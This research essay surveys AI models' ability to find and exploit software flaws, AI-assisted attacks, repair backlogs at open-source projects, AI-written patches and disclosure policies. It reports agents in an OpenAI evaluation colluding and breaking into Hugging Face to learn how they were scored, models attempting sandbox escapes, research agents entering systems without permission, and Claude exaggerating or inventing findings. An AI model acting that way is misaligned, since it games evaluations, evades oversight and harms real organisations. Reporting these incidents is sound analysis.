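Both benchmarks give the model the location of the flaw. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, includes a test in which the model has to find a flaw itself and exploit it, starting from an entry point into an open-source program that OSS-Fuzz already covers. Anthropic used about 830 entry points in 228 projects. The card also reports an exploit test on Firefox 147, in which the model starts with crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found and Mozilla has since fixed.

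| Result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least caused a memory error | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took control of what the program runs | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

All three models found flaws about equally often, but Mythos 5.1 took control of a program four times as often as Opus 5, though on only about 2% of the targets. The similar scores for finding flaws might also mean that about 80% is close to the highest score this test allows. Anthropic's earlier system card for Opus 5 describes it as a general-purpose model with no special training in security, and reports that it had become better at finding flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

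This helps reconcile Anthropic with its critics. Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at *finding* vulnerabilities, and these later results are at least compatible with that. But Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because it could turn flaws into complete attacks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from the research group Epoch AI, supports Anthropic on this point, concluding that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Earlier benchmarks did not show the jump because the leading models already scored close to full marks on them.

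The 98% success rate on Firefox comes from a test that leaves out the browser's sandbox and several other defences. The model can also look through the available crashes and pick a promising one, so it could score very highly by reliably exploiting a few of the easier flaws, even if it could not exploit the rest.

Mythos 5.1 also reached full code execution in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. It had ten attempts at each flaw, so it must have exploited at least 23 of the 41. Mythos Preview exploited 21 with six attempts at each, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it is better at finding vulnerabilities and tried to escape its test environment less often.

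### Models that attackers can download

Anthropic and OpenAI can filter requests and close accounts, but they can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. How far these models trail the best closed ones therefore matters a good deal to attackers.

In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 reached full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the US models reached it on 20, close to what Lee and Brumley had found for Mythos Preview. The government result is useful support because Anthropic had run its own models on the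 benchmark.

Kimi K3 did better on a cyber range, a simulated network for an agent to break into, where it completed the attack in one attempt. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the network had a deliberate path for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company's security staff might have stopped the same attack early.

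That month AISI compared two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on short security tasks and cyber ranges. It estimated that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December it reported that an open-weight model had for the first time matched a leading closed model from the middle of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers tests of both models on three new ranges with stronger defences, the hardest of which neither model completed. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

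In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months. Widely available models reached that level on cyber ranges in about six months. Their ability to build exploits may lag behind, because a model can get far through a network using stolen passwords and other people's exploits. Kimi K3 scored zero on ExploitBench in July, which is a reason not to assume that its successor can match Mythos 5 on that benchmark too.

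The danger can grow even if the gap in months stays the same, because the closed models keep improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI could not yet tell whether these results marked a faster trend or a single jump.

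### How well investigators can show that an attacker used AI

To confirm that an attack involved AI, an investigator needs evidence such as the agent's logs, its instructions or the model provider's records. Victims rarely have any of these. They can see that an attack was fast or went on all night, but neither shows that AI was involved, because ordinary scripts have run quickly and without breaks for decades.

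The clearest case comes from a security evaluation run by OpenAI, not from criminals. In July 2026 agents in the evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. AI involvement is certain, and the target was a real company rather than a test environment, but the case does not show how many criminals have agents this capable.

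The best-known evidence of a state-backed attack using AI comes from the model's developer. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers, like defenders, had to deal with false positives. Anthropic could see what its model had done, which puts AI involvement beyond reasonable doubt, but its estimate of Claude's share of the work is harder for outsiders to check.

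In the largest criminal case, which security researchers uncovered, a hacker set agents on more than 1,200 websites starting on 25 September 2026. Over the following weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). The researchers identified the tools as a combination of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, and estimated that they cost about $5,000. These details are unlikely to appear in a victim's logs, so this also counts as a confirmed case.

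The $5,000 comes to about $4 per website and $50 per break-in, not counting the hacker's time. The agents failed on more than nine out of ten sites, but that hardly matters at $4 per attempt. The low price per break-in doesn't show that the agents found new flaws, since many companies leave old flaws unfixed.

India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, has issued several warnings, with varying evidence that AI was involved. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes incidents in which attackers altered business records or approvals and then let the normal payment systems send out the money. CERT-In calls these attacks AI-assisted, but a dishonest clerk could have used every method it lists without AI. The public evidence doesn't show that AI was involved in these incidents, though CERT-In may well know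 more than it has published.

CERT-In also found attackers using agent software in business, government and universities, in some cases to build exploits for known flaws by studying the patches. It has named a group, Crafty Falcon, and the tools the group used to automate a wave of attacks on financial firms. Named tools are better evidence than speed alone. Separately, CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation had gone beyond their instructions and entered systems without permission, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

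An attack on the coding platform OpenCode in October 2026 is a weaker case. The attackers got into about one in seventy user accounts and spent the owners' money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. OpenCode's founder, Dax Raad, blamed an autonomous AI model that had been attacking "non-stop" for 48 hours. He may be right, but a simple script could also attack continuously for that long.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that autonomous attacks are becoming more common because the tools have improved. That is plausible given the test results, but it is an expert's impression, and no public count separates confirmed cases from suspected ones. Such a count would miss careful attackers, who run downloaded models on their own computers and leave no records with an AI company.

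The known cases support fears about unpatched flaws more than fears about zero-days. India's cybercrime coordination centre reports that attackers who target banks get in through unpatched software or badly configured servers. The attackers CERT-In describes study patches, which is the task ExploitBench sets. An agent that can do this well is most dangerous in the weeks between a patch's release and its installation.

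### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of known vulnerabilities, and that share has held steady, according to Clubic's November report on the year's 100,000 new records. People who doubt the alarm about AI can point out that the average flaw hasn't become more likely to be exploited, even though many more are being discovered.

But the total has doubled, so a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. On these figures, attackers used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. If AI tools had mostly added obscure flaws that don't interest attackers, the share should have fallen. The count for 2026 will probably rise, since investigators often discover months later that attackers had been using a flaw.

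The increase doesn't show that the attackers used AI. A criminal with ordinary tools also benefits when defenders publish twice as many flaws, each with a description and a patch to study. Better monitoring could also raise the count by catching attacks that would once have gone unnoticed.

The time from publication to attack has the same limitation. *M-Trends 2026*, which put the mean at a week before the patch, covers the year before Mythos Preview appeared, so the newest models played no part in the mean's fall since 2018. Agents that read patches could shorten the time between a patch and the first attack, but they can't explain attacks that came before the patch, because those attackers had found or bought the flaw some other way. A better measure for this question would exclude zero-days and track how soon after each patch the first exploit appears.

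CERT-In has measured a different interval, the time between attackers getting in and doing damage. In one campaign against Indian targets, agents cut this from days to a few hours. Security staff would have to notice and stop such an intrusion within a single shift, since quicker patching would not help once the attackers were inside.

### Whether more blockchain theft means more AI

Blockchain thefts are public, but they may be a poor guide to whether AI attacks are rising. Immunefi, which runs bug bounties for blockchain projects, attributes most of the 2026 losses to stolen keys and infrastructure rather than flaws in contract code. This fits Marc Zeller's objection to the warning about DeFi.

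The Coldcard theft also did not involve contract code. Coldcard is a hardware wallet, a device that stores the keys to its owner's bitcoin. Anyone who obtains those keys can spend the bitcoin without using a smart contract, so the theft is not evidence of how well agents attack contracts.

A rise in total losses would be weak evidence that attackers were using AI, even if contract flaws had caused all of the losses. When the price of a token doubles, so does the recorded loss from stealing the same number of tokens. A few large thefts can also dominate the totals, as they did in Xiao and colleagues' simulation, and a single large theft can produce a record total in a year when losses were otherwise low.

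Stolen keys do not rule out the use of AI, because an agent that can search a network for flaws can also search it for passwords. AI may have been involved in both the attack on OpenCode, which targeted user accounts, and the Indian payment thefts, which relied on approvals.

The number of thefts would be a better indicator of whether criminals are using agents than the amount stolen. Agents make it cheap to search contracts too small to interest a human thief, like those in the SCONE-bench sweep. If criminals adopt agents for this, the first sign will probably be a growing number of small thefts from neglected contracts, including some whose source code was never public. Together, these thefts could total less than the loss from one stolen key and would barely change the annual loss figures.

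## Whether repairs keep pace with discovery

By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to open-source maintainers and knew of repairs for 97 (6%). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of repairs for 629 (12%). Although the share with a known repair doubled, the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Over those months, maintainers repaired about 100 findings a month while Anthropic reported about 650. Repairs have sped up a little. Garrity found 421 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard in early September, and maintainers made another 208 over the next eight weeks. At that rate, the outstanding reports would take more than three years to clear even if Anthropic sent no more. The actual time should be shorter, because maintainers will decide that some findings aren't worth repairing.

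### Why most reports have no known repair

The recency of many reports explains only part of the backlog. More than two thirds of the reports went out after May, and a maintainer who received one in late October could hardly have released a repair by 2 November. But even if all 629 repairs had been for reports sent by May, 61% of those reports would still have no known repair after more than five months. Some of these earlier reports were probably duplicates. If a fifth were, the share without a known repair would be about half. The true share is surely higher, because maintainers must have repaired some of the newer findings too.

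Maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it. Anthropic counts a repair even if the maintainer never replied or published an advisory, but only if it notices the repair. It seems to miss some public records. The dashboard counts 230 CVE records, while VulnCheck has traced 442 to Anthropic by searching advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own ledger. Adding all 442 to the 629 known repairs would raise the repaired share only to 21%, even though many repairs would be counted twice. Completely unannounced repairs leave no CVE record, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many there are. Anthropic could estimate the number by taking a random sample of a few hundred reported flaws and checking whether they are still in the current code.

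Much of the gap probably exists because many findings are unimportant. curl's maintainers decided that most of the OSS Scanner findings they had assessed were not vulnerabilities, and a busy project may leave an ordinary bug alone for months. But maintainers consider many of the findings serious. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, maintainers rated 51.3% critical or high, while Claude rated 91.5% that way. These findings may be more serious than the rest, since a maintainer is more likely to rate a flaw that seems worth repairing.

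Attackers have shown little interest so far. VulnCheck knows of attacks using 2 of the 442 flaws, compared with about six expected at the 1.4% rate for vulnerabilities in general, though many of these records are only weeks or months old.

It is harder to tell how many reports went unrepaired because maintainers were overloaded. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports by November, so at least 3,000 had a reply but no known repair. Those maintainers may have been too busy to write a repair, or they may have disagreed with the report. Anthropic's reports alone average between seven and eight per project, which many projects could manage if they received no others.

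Other programmes have much higher repair rates. GitHub (2023) reported that maintainers had repaired about 80% of the flaws in its advisory database, and 96% of those found by its own Security Lab. That database covers flaws someone considered worth an advisory, and maintainers had often had years to repair them. Cornelißen's small AI search is a closer comparison. It reported 120 findings to 15 projects, after cross-checking each one, and 80% now have a repair. Cornelißen promotes the service in the article that gives these figures, but the result suggests that maintainers will repair AI-found flaws when the reports are few and carefully checked.

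### VulnCheck's figure of 217

VulnCheck's November review counted 217 repairs out of 37,966 findings, or 0.6%, far below Anthropic's figure of 12%. Only 15 of those repairs were new since September. Poireault asked Anthropic about the review but had received no response by publication.

Using all 37,966 findings as the denominator is unfair to maintainers, because nobody had sent them most of those findings. It is fairer as a criticism of Anthropic, which holds thousands of possible flaws that no maintainer knows about. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out the possible flaws it already had. Since then, the number of possible flaws has grown faster than the number of reports. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. The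 early repairs were good for users, but someone still had to read reports about flaws that were already fixed.

The numerator is the 217 ledger entries marked "fixed". Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's headline figure of 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. Anthropic names the project in a ledger entry only after the entry's disclosure window closes, and its policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing the technical details. A repair could therefore raise the headline figure immediately while the ledger entry stays marked "disclosed" for weeks.

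This delay probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it. Anthropic had counted 421 repairs by 8 September. The 45-day delay had passed for all of them by late October, yet the ledger of 2 November marked only 217 entries as fixed. Anthropic may have made exceptions under its policy or neglected to update the entries. Garrity is right that the ledger and the dashboard don't reconcile. But his figure of 15 new repairs mainly shows that Anthropic updates its ledger slowly, since the dashboard recorded 208 over the same period.

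### The work behind a repair

An ImageMagick maintainer told the team running the GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reading and understanding one security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a repair. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios in March that popular projects used to receive two or three reports a week and less popular ones about one a month. By then, some were getting hundreds at a time. At the ImageMagick maintainer's pace, 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours to read. Many maintainers do this work in the evenings after another job.

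At curl, assessing a report takes longer than fixing the flaw. Stenberg says that reports rarely include a fix, but that writing one is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the problem. His experience may not apply to larger programs, where one fix can affect many files.

When a report does include a fix, the maintainer has to check whether it works and whether it breaks anything. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, describes doing this as a packager for Gentoo, a Linux distribution. Projects can't always ignore a contrived report, because it may already have a CVE record with an absurdly high severity score. Security scanners then flag the software, and users complain to the maintainers.

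Security reports also compete with ordinary contributions for maintainers' time. Madelyn Olson helps maintain Valkey, an open-source data store. Her *Security Learnings from the Open Source Front Line* (2026) reports that the number of individual code changes rose by 55% and the volume of incoming code by 500% over the project's last six-month release cycle. She attributes the growth to AI coding tools.

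Some maintainers have responded by pausing security work. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects and assigns CVE identifiers for them, suspended all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026. It was following curl's example, and it invited other projects to join. The web framework Express did so publicly. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that volunteers kept watch for emergencies and none came. The foundation published 34 CVE records in September, its highest monthly total, despite stopping on the 17th. The lack of emergencies is mildly reassuring about short breaks, but the volunteers still had to deal with the reports that arrived during the pause when they returned.

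Even a very large company can fall behind on repairs, though more staff would help. In mid-May, dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met to discuss the flaws Anthropic's model was finding in the company's code. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft was struggling to repair them quickly enough. Microsoft's record of more than 1,400 repairs in October suggests it has since greatly increased its capacity. Volunteer projects have no comparable workforce.

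Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers should stop treating outside reports as special. In his view, maintainers used to owe researchers a prompt answer because the researchers supplied scarce knowledge. Now that maintainers can run the same models themselves, he considers an unknown sender's report worth about as much as a model's raw output. A project that took his advice could work through one list of findings at its own pace, but it would risk overlooking the careful reports that still arrive from strangers.

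### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

The pilot, called Codename MDASH, tested whether a company could do most of the checking before maintainers saw anything. It covered six projects that GitHub's security fund had already supported:

- AutoGPT, a tool for building AI agents
- Caddy, a web server
- Express
- FastMCP, a toolkit for connecting models to other software
- ImageMagick, which edits and converts images
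- Netty, a networking library

Wolf and Cochran report that 99 of the model's thousands of raw findings reached maintainers. Each came with a specific repair from Microsoft's researchers. 商傳媒 adds that manual checking took about two days per project.

By 15 November the maintainers had repaired 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of those repairs in official releases. The 56% repair rate is more than four times Anthropic's, even though the six projects seem to have received more reports each, with an average of 16 or 17, roughly twice the average for Anthropic's 680 projects. This gives some support to the idea that checked reports with repairs attached save maintainers work.

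The comparison isn't controlled, though. The six projects had received money and security training and had agreed to take part, while many of Anthropic's reports went to projects that had received neither money nor training. OSS Scanner's reports also include proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*), so an attached fix alone may not explain the difference. In the pilot, a person had checked both the flaw and the repair. To find out which part matters, GitHub could send some projects checked reports with repairs and others checked reports without them.

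Scale is the other uncertainty. At two days per project, a team would need 1,360 days to check all 680 projects on Anthropic's list. Several large companies could do this together, but they would have to repeat the checks as the models improved and the code changed.

### Whether AI can write the repairs

Models could relieve maintainers of more work if the models' patches were reliable. Meta's *AutoPatchBench benchmark AI powered security fixes* (2025) describes an early Google system that repaired 15% of a set of flaws found by fuzzing. In the final of DARPA's competition in August 2025, the competing systems together repaired 68% of the planted flaws, and they had tests to check their patches.

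A less favourable result came from FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), a study by 1Password, which makes a password manager. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six real vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim and three other programs. Each complete repair required changes in several places. In the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, one of the researchers, said they chose flaws less than two months old so that the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

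Each model wrote 540 patches for each flaw, for a total of 6,480. The researchers varied the working environment and the instructions, and some instructions deliberately misdescribed the cause of the flaw or the right way to repair it. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports these results for the other 6,080:

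| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Repaired the flaw and left the program's other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Repaired the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

1Password's team had expected more than 67% of the patches to be complete repairs with no side effects. Only 31% met that standard when the instructions contained only correct information, and 15% did when they contained wrong information. More than a third of the patches that repaired the flaw were fragile, meaning that they blocked the known route to the dangerous code without removing the danger, so someone might still reach it by another route. Excluding the fragile patches left about 17%.

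An attempted repair cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic checks. About one attempt in four produced a clean repair, so each clean repair cost about $10 on average, which is trivial. Having an expert identify the good patches is the expensive part, especially since a bad patch may pass the available tests.

The study is less precise than its 6,080 patches suggest, because they cover only six flaws. Success rates varied considerably among those flaws, so another six could have given a very different average. The six were also deliberately hard cases, whereas many flaws in Anthropic's ledger are memory errors in a single function, which should be easier to repair. After publication, critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back, and it added this caveat to its post in October. Stronger models have come out since.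 1Password has released its tools and all the patches, so other researchers could repeat the test.

When Google announced DeepMind's patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025, the agent had contributed 72 security fixes over six months to open-source projects, some of them very large. CodeMender tests its patches for side effects, and human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. Google counted only the patches that passed and didn't say how many it discarded, while 1Password counted every attempt. The two results are compatible, because an agent that succeeds only a quarter of the time could still produce 72 good patches if people discarded the rest. CodeMender's record therefore doesn't show that maintainers can merge a model's patches without review.

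*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes for ordinary bugs. The fixes had passed the automatic tests of a popular coding benchmark, but the maintainers would have rejected many of them. In a smaller check of 27 problems, the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept in only one.

Anthropic told 1Password that models now write patches faster than people can verify them. It recommends testing a patch by running the repaired program instead of only reading the code, and having experts make the final decision. Better tests would help most with incomplete repairs, such as those in FLAWED, because an agent could keep trying until every known attack failed. They would help less with unwanted side effects, because a test can only catch changes in behaviour that somebody thought to check. EVMbench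 found that agents repaired most smart contract flaws once someone had explained the faulty mechanism. FLAWED also provided correct explanations but saw only a small improvement, perhaps because its repairs involved more code.

If Stenberg is right that confirmed flaws are usually quick to repair, even perfect AI patches would save curl's maintainers only a small part of their time. Such patches would help much more on programs such as Linux and Chrome, where writing the repair is a large job.

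### From the repair to the user

A repair first goes into a project's main branch, the copy of the code that developers are working on. Most users run an official release instead, often an older one. For the repair to reach them, someone has to copy it to each release the project still supports, a step called backporting, and then publish a new version. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, 41 of the 55 repairs had not yet appeared in an official release.

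Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw on the main branch but forget to include the repair in the latest release. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca searched well-known open-source projects for such cases. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that his automated search had produced thousands of results. He didn't say how many he had confirmed, and some could be versions that never contained the flaw, but he had found serious vulnerabilities in popular projects. The maintainers usually knew the change was a security repair, because they had named the advisory in their description of it.

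Nisimi blames missing backports on manual work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to put off building tools to copy repairs to those versions. Some maintainers have such tools but forget to use them. Missing backports are particularly dangerous because the repair is public, so attackers can learn about the flaw while users believe they have the latest safe version. Anthropic's 629 could include some of these cases if maintainers mistakenly thought they had released a repair.

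Backporting is a more promising job for AI than writing a new repair, because the agent has a correct example to copy and only needs to fit it to slightly different code. Olson reports that AI tools already help maintainers backport fixes faster. An agent could also run Nisimi's search on a project before each release, which would take very little work from the maintainers.

Users are often slow to install the new version too. An older survey of over 4,600 GitHub projects, cited in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025), found that 81.5% used outdated components. Caution may be the main reason. In a 2026 Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, 28% said fixes wait mostly because an update might break something, and 22% blamed a lack of time. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) also reports that 83% were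 concerned about the volume of updates but only 44% felt prepared for it. The post's author runs ActiveState, a software company that helped sponsor the survey.

These answers suggest that faster discovery could backfire. If AI-found flaws double the number of security releases, a company that fears breakage may install a smaller share of them. A serious repair could then wait behind several minor ones. Companies would have more reason for caution if AI-written patches quietly changed a program's behaviour, as a fifth of those in the FLAWED study did.

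#### Contracts that nobody can change

When a smart contract's code is fixed, developers can deploy a corrected version at a new address, but the money stays in the vulnerable contract until its owners move it. The developers then have to persuade every user to withdraw, including those who have forgotten about their deposit or lost interest in the project. Some users have also given the old contract permission to take tokens from their wallets, and they may remain exposed after withdrawing unless they cancel that permission.

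If the contract has a pause switch, the developers can stop withdrawals while they prepare a replacement, though this also locks up honest users' money. Without one, a well-meaning researcher may have to take the funds before a thief does and then return them, as happened with one flaw in the sweep of 2,849 contracts. This protects the existing deposits but doesn't fix the flaw, so any later deposits are at risk.

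The share of flaws with a patch is a poor measure of repair for smart contracts that already hold people's money. A better measure would be how much money remains in the vulnerable contract a day or a week after the developers learn of the flaw. Balances are public, so researchers could measure this exactly. AI patching benchmarks such as EVMbench test only whether an agent can correct the code, which is the easier part of repairing these contracts.

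### Money and staff for maintainers

Anthropic promised $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security when it launched Glasswing, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). Only the donations can pay people, because the credits are for running Anthropic's own models. The credits can help maintainers check reports or draft repairs, but they also fund searches that produce more reports.

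The $4 million comes to about $790 for each of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November. At the $72 an hour implied by Contrast Security's example, that would buy about 11 hours of work, enough to judge most reports and repair the simpler flaws. But Anthropic didn't hand out the money per report, and many of the 680 projects may have received none of it. The $4 million was also a one-time pledge, while the number of reports will keep growing.

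GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays projects directly. Its fourth round invested more than $500,000 in 50 projects, or about $10,000 each, and gave maintainers access to experts and security tools, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. At the same hourly rate, $10,000 pays for about 140 hours. Maintainers of a project that received as many reports as curl did in 2026 would use up those hours just reading the reports.

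The training may be worth more than the money. The maintainers of evcc, a program for charging electric cars, joined an earlier round with people from 66 other projects. They attended about 20 online sessions in September 2025 and completed practical tasks between sessions. evcc's *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (2026) praises the programme. Better-trained maintainers may well judge reports faster, but GitHub hasn't published a comparison of repair times at funded and unfunded projects. Its November pilot had good results but doesn't provide that comparison, because all six projects had received support from the fund.

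*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that many projects still lack reliable funding for upkeep. One-off grants don't solve this, because a maintainer can't give up another job for a month's pay. Stenberg has asked companies to pay for permanent developers, which would help curl more than additional model credits.

The Linux Foundation survey offers some indirect evidence that paying people speeds up repairs. Among teams with a person or group responsible for AI-related threats, 43% repair most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams, but these teams may belong to richer organisations that would patch quickly anyway. Only 30% of the teams surveyed had anyone in that role.

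## Whether secrecy still protects unrepaired flaws

An embargo protects users only as long as no attacker finds the flaw independently. Meanwhile, users who don't know about the flaw can't switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. An embargo is worthwhile if other people rarely find the same flaw, which seemed to be the case before language models.

### Rediscovery before and after language models

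In 2017 RAND, a US research organisation, studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of flaws in widely used software and put the figure at 15% to 20%. The flaws RAND studied were probably harder to find than average, because their owners had kept them secret to use them.

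If the yearly chance of rediscovery is *r* and stays constant, the chance within *d* days is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365)

If the chance that someone else finds an undisclosed flaw is 5.7% a year, the chance within 90 days is about 1.4%, rising to about 5% if the annual figure is 20%. On either estimate, a 90-day embargo would usually have held.

These estimates come from a time when searchers had different skills and looked in different places. If *n* people run the same model on the same code during an embargo, and each run has a chance *q* of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 50 runs, that is about 5% for a flaw the model finds once in 1,000 runs, and over 99% for one it finds once in ten. Flaws that a model rarely finds mostly stay hidden, so the flaws people report with its help tend to be easy ones that others are likely to find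 too.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux kernel developer, wrote that separate groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a repair. His observation doesn't give a rediscovery rate, which would require counting the flaws that only one group reported. Different tools also miss different flaws. AISLE found six in curl after Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security found nothing more. An embargo may therefore still keep a flaw secret if finding it took an unusual tool or an expensive search.

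### How long each policy keeps a flaw secret

The main sources for current disclosure rules are Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* and Anthropic's disclosure policy. Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories* sets out that project's ordinary rules. AiSeek's *Bitcoin Core Alters Bug Disclosure Policy as AI Audits Surface 4,962 Findings* (2026), which summarises CoinDesk reporting, covers the project's October change to those rules.

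| Organisation and type of flaw | Limit on secrecy | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 planned from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | Report to the vendor |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | Report to the maintainer |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if critical or high severity, otherwise 45 | Report to the maintainer |
| OpenAI (policy of June 2025) | No default limit | |
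| Linux, found with AI | No secrecy | |
| Linux, other flaws | 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases | Start of the repair's release |
| Bitcoin Core, easily found | Until a prompt special release | |
| Bitcoin Core, low severity | Two weeks | Major release containing the repair |
| Bitcoin Core, medium or high severity | Two weeks | End of support for the last affected version |

Project Zero and Anthropic both shorten the limit to 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw.

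#### Project Zero

From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to repair a flaw, and gave users another 30 days to install the repair if it arrived in time. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of this arrangement in November. She argues that AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw, and that they can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Withholding the details after a patch therefore gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

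Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes on day 90 whether or not a patch exists. A vendor that ships a patch on day 47 gives its users 43 days to install it before the details appear, compared with 30 under the old rule, while a vendor that waits until day 89 gives them one day. Vendors therefore have a reason to patch quickly even before the limit falls to 60 days.

Many vendors are far from ready for a 30-day limit. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had resolved by 3 November. Of these, 38 took more than 30 days and 21 took more than 60. At that pace, a 30-day limit would make two thirds of the flaws public before their repairs were ready. Vendors may speed up when the deadline changes, but Google has trouble meeting even the present 90-day limit. Six other reports had passed it without a repair, five of them about Google's own Android software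 or Pixel phones. For 46 of the 57 resolved reports, Project Zero doesn't know when the repair first reached a user's device.

#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's new limits are defaults, and it may add 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, it aims to involve an outside coordinator. A patch ends the wait early, but Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details for another 30 days, instead of the previous 45. It also tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports.

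These deadlines are hard to reconcile with the repair backlog. If Anthropic kept reporting flaws to maintainers several times faster than they repair them, most newly reported flaws would still be unrepaired at their deadline. Anthropic could avoid publishing hundreds of open flaws a month by sending fewer reports, but then maintainers wouldn't know about the flaws it held back.

OpenAI's disclosure policy, published in June 2025, set no default deadline for making flaws public because the company expected AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Maintainers therefore avoid a deadline they can't meet, but a vendor that ignores a report faces less pressure to act, and anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it until it is fixed.

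Anthropic can prove roughly when it found a flaw, without revealing the flaw, by publishing a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Anyone who has the document can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work out the document from the code, and changing a single letter produces a different code. Anthropic writes a full description of each flaw and publishes only the description's hash and the date before it notifies the maintainer. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the description so that others can check that it matches the hash.

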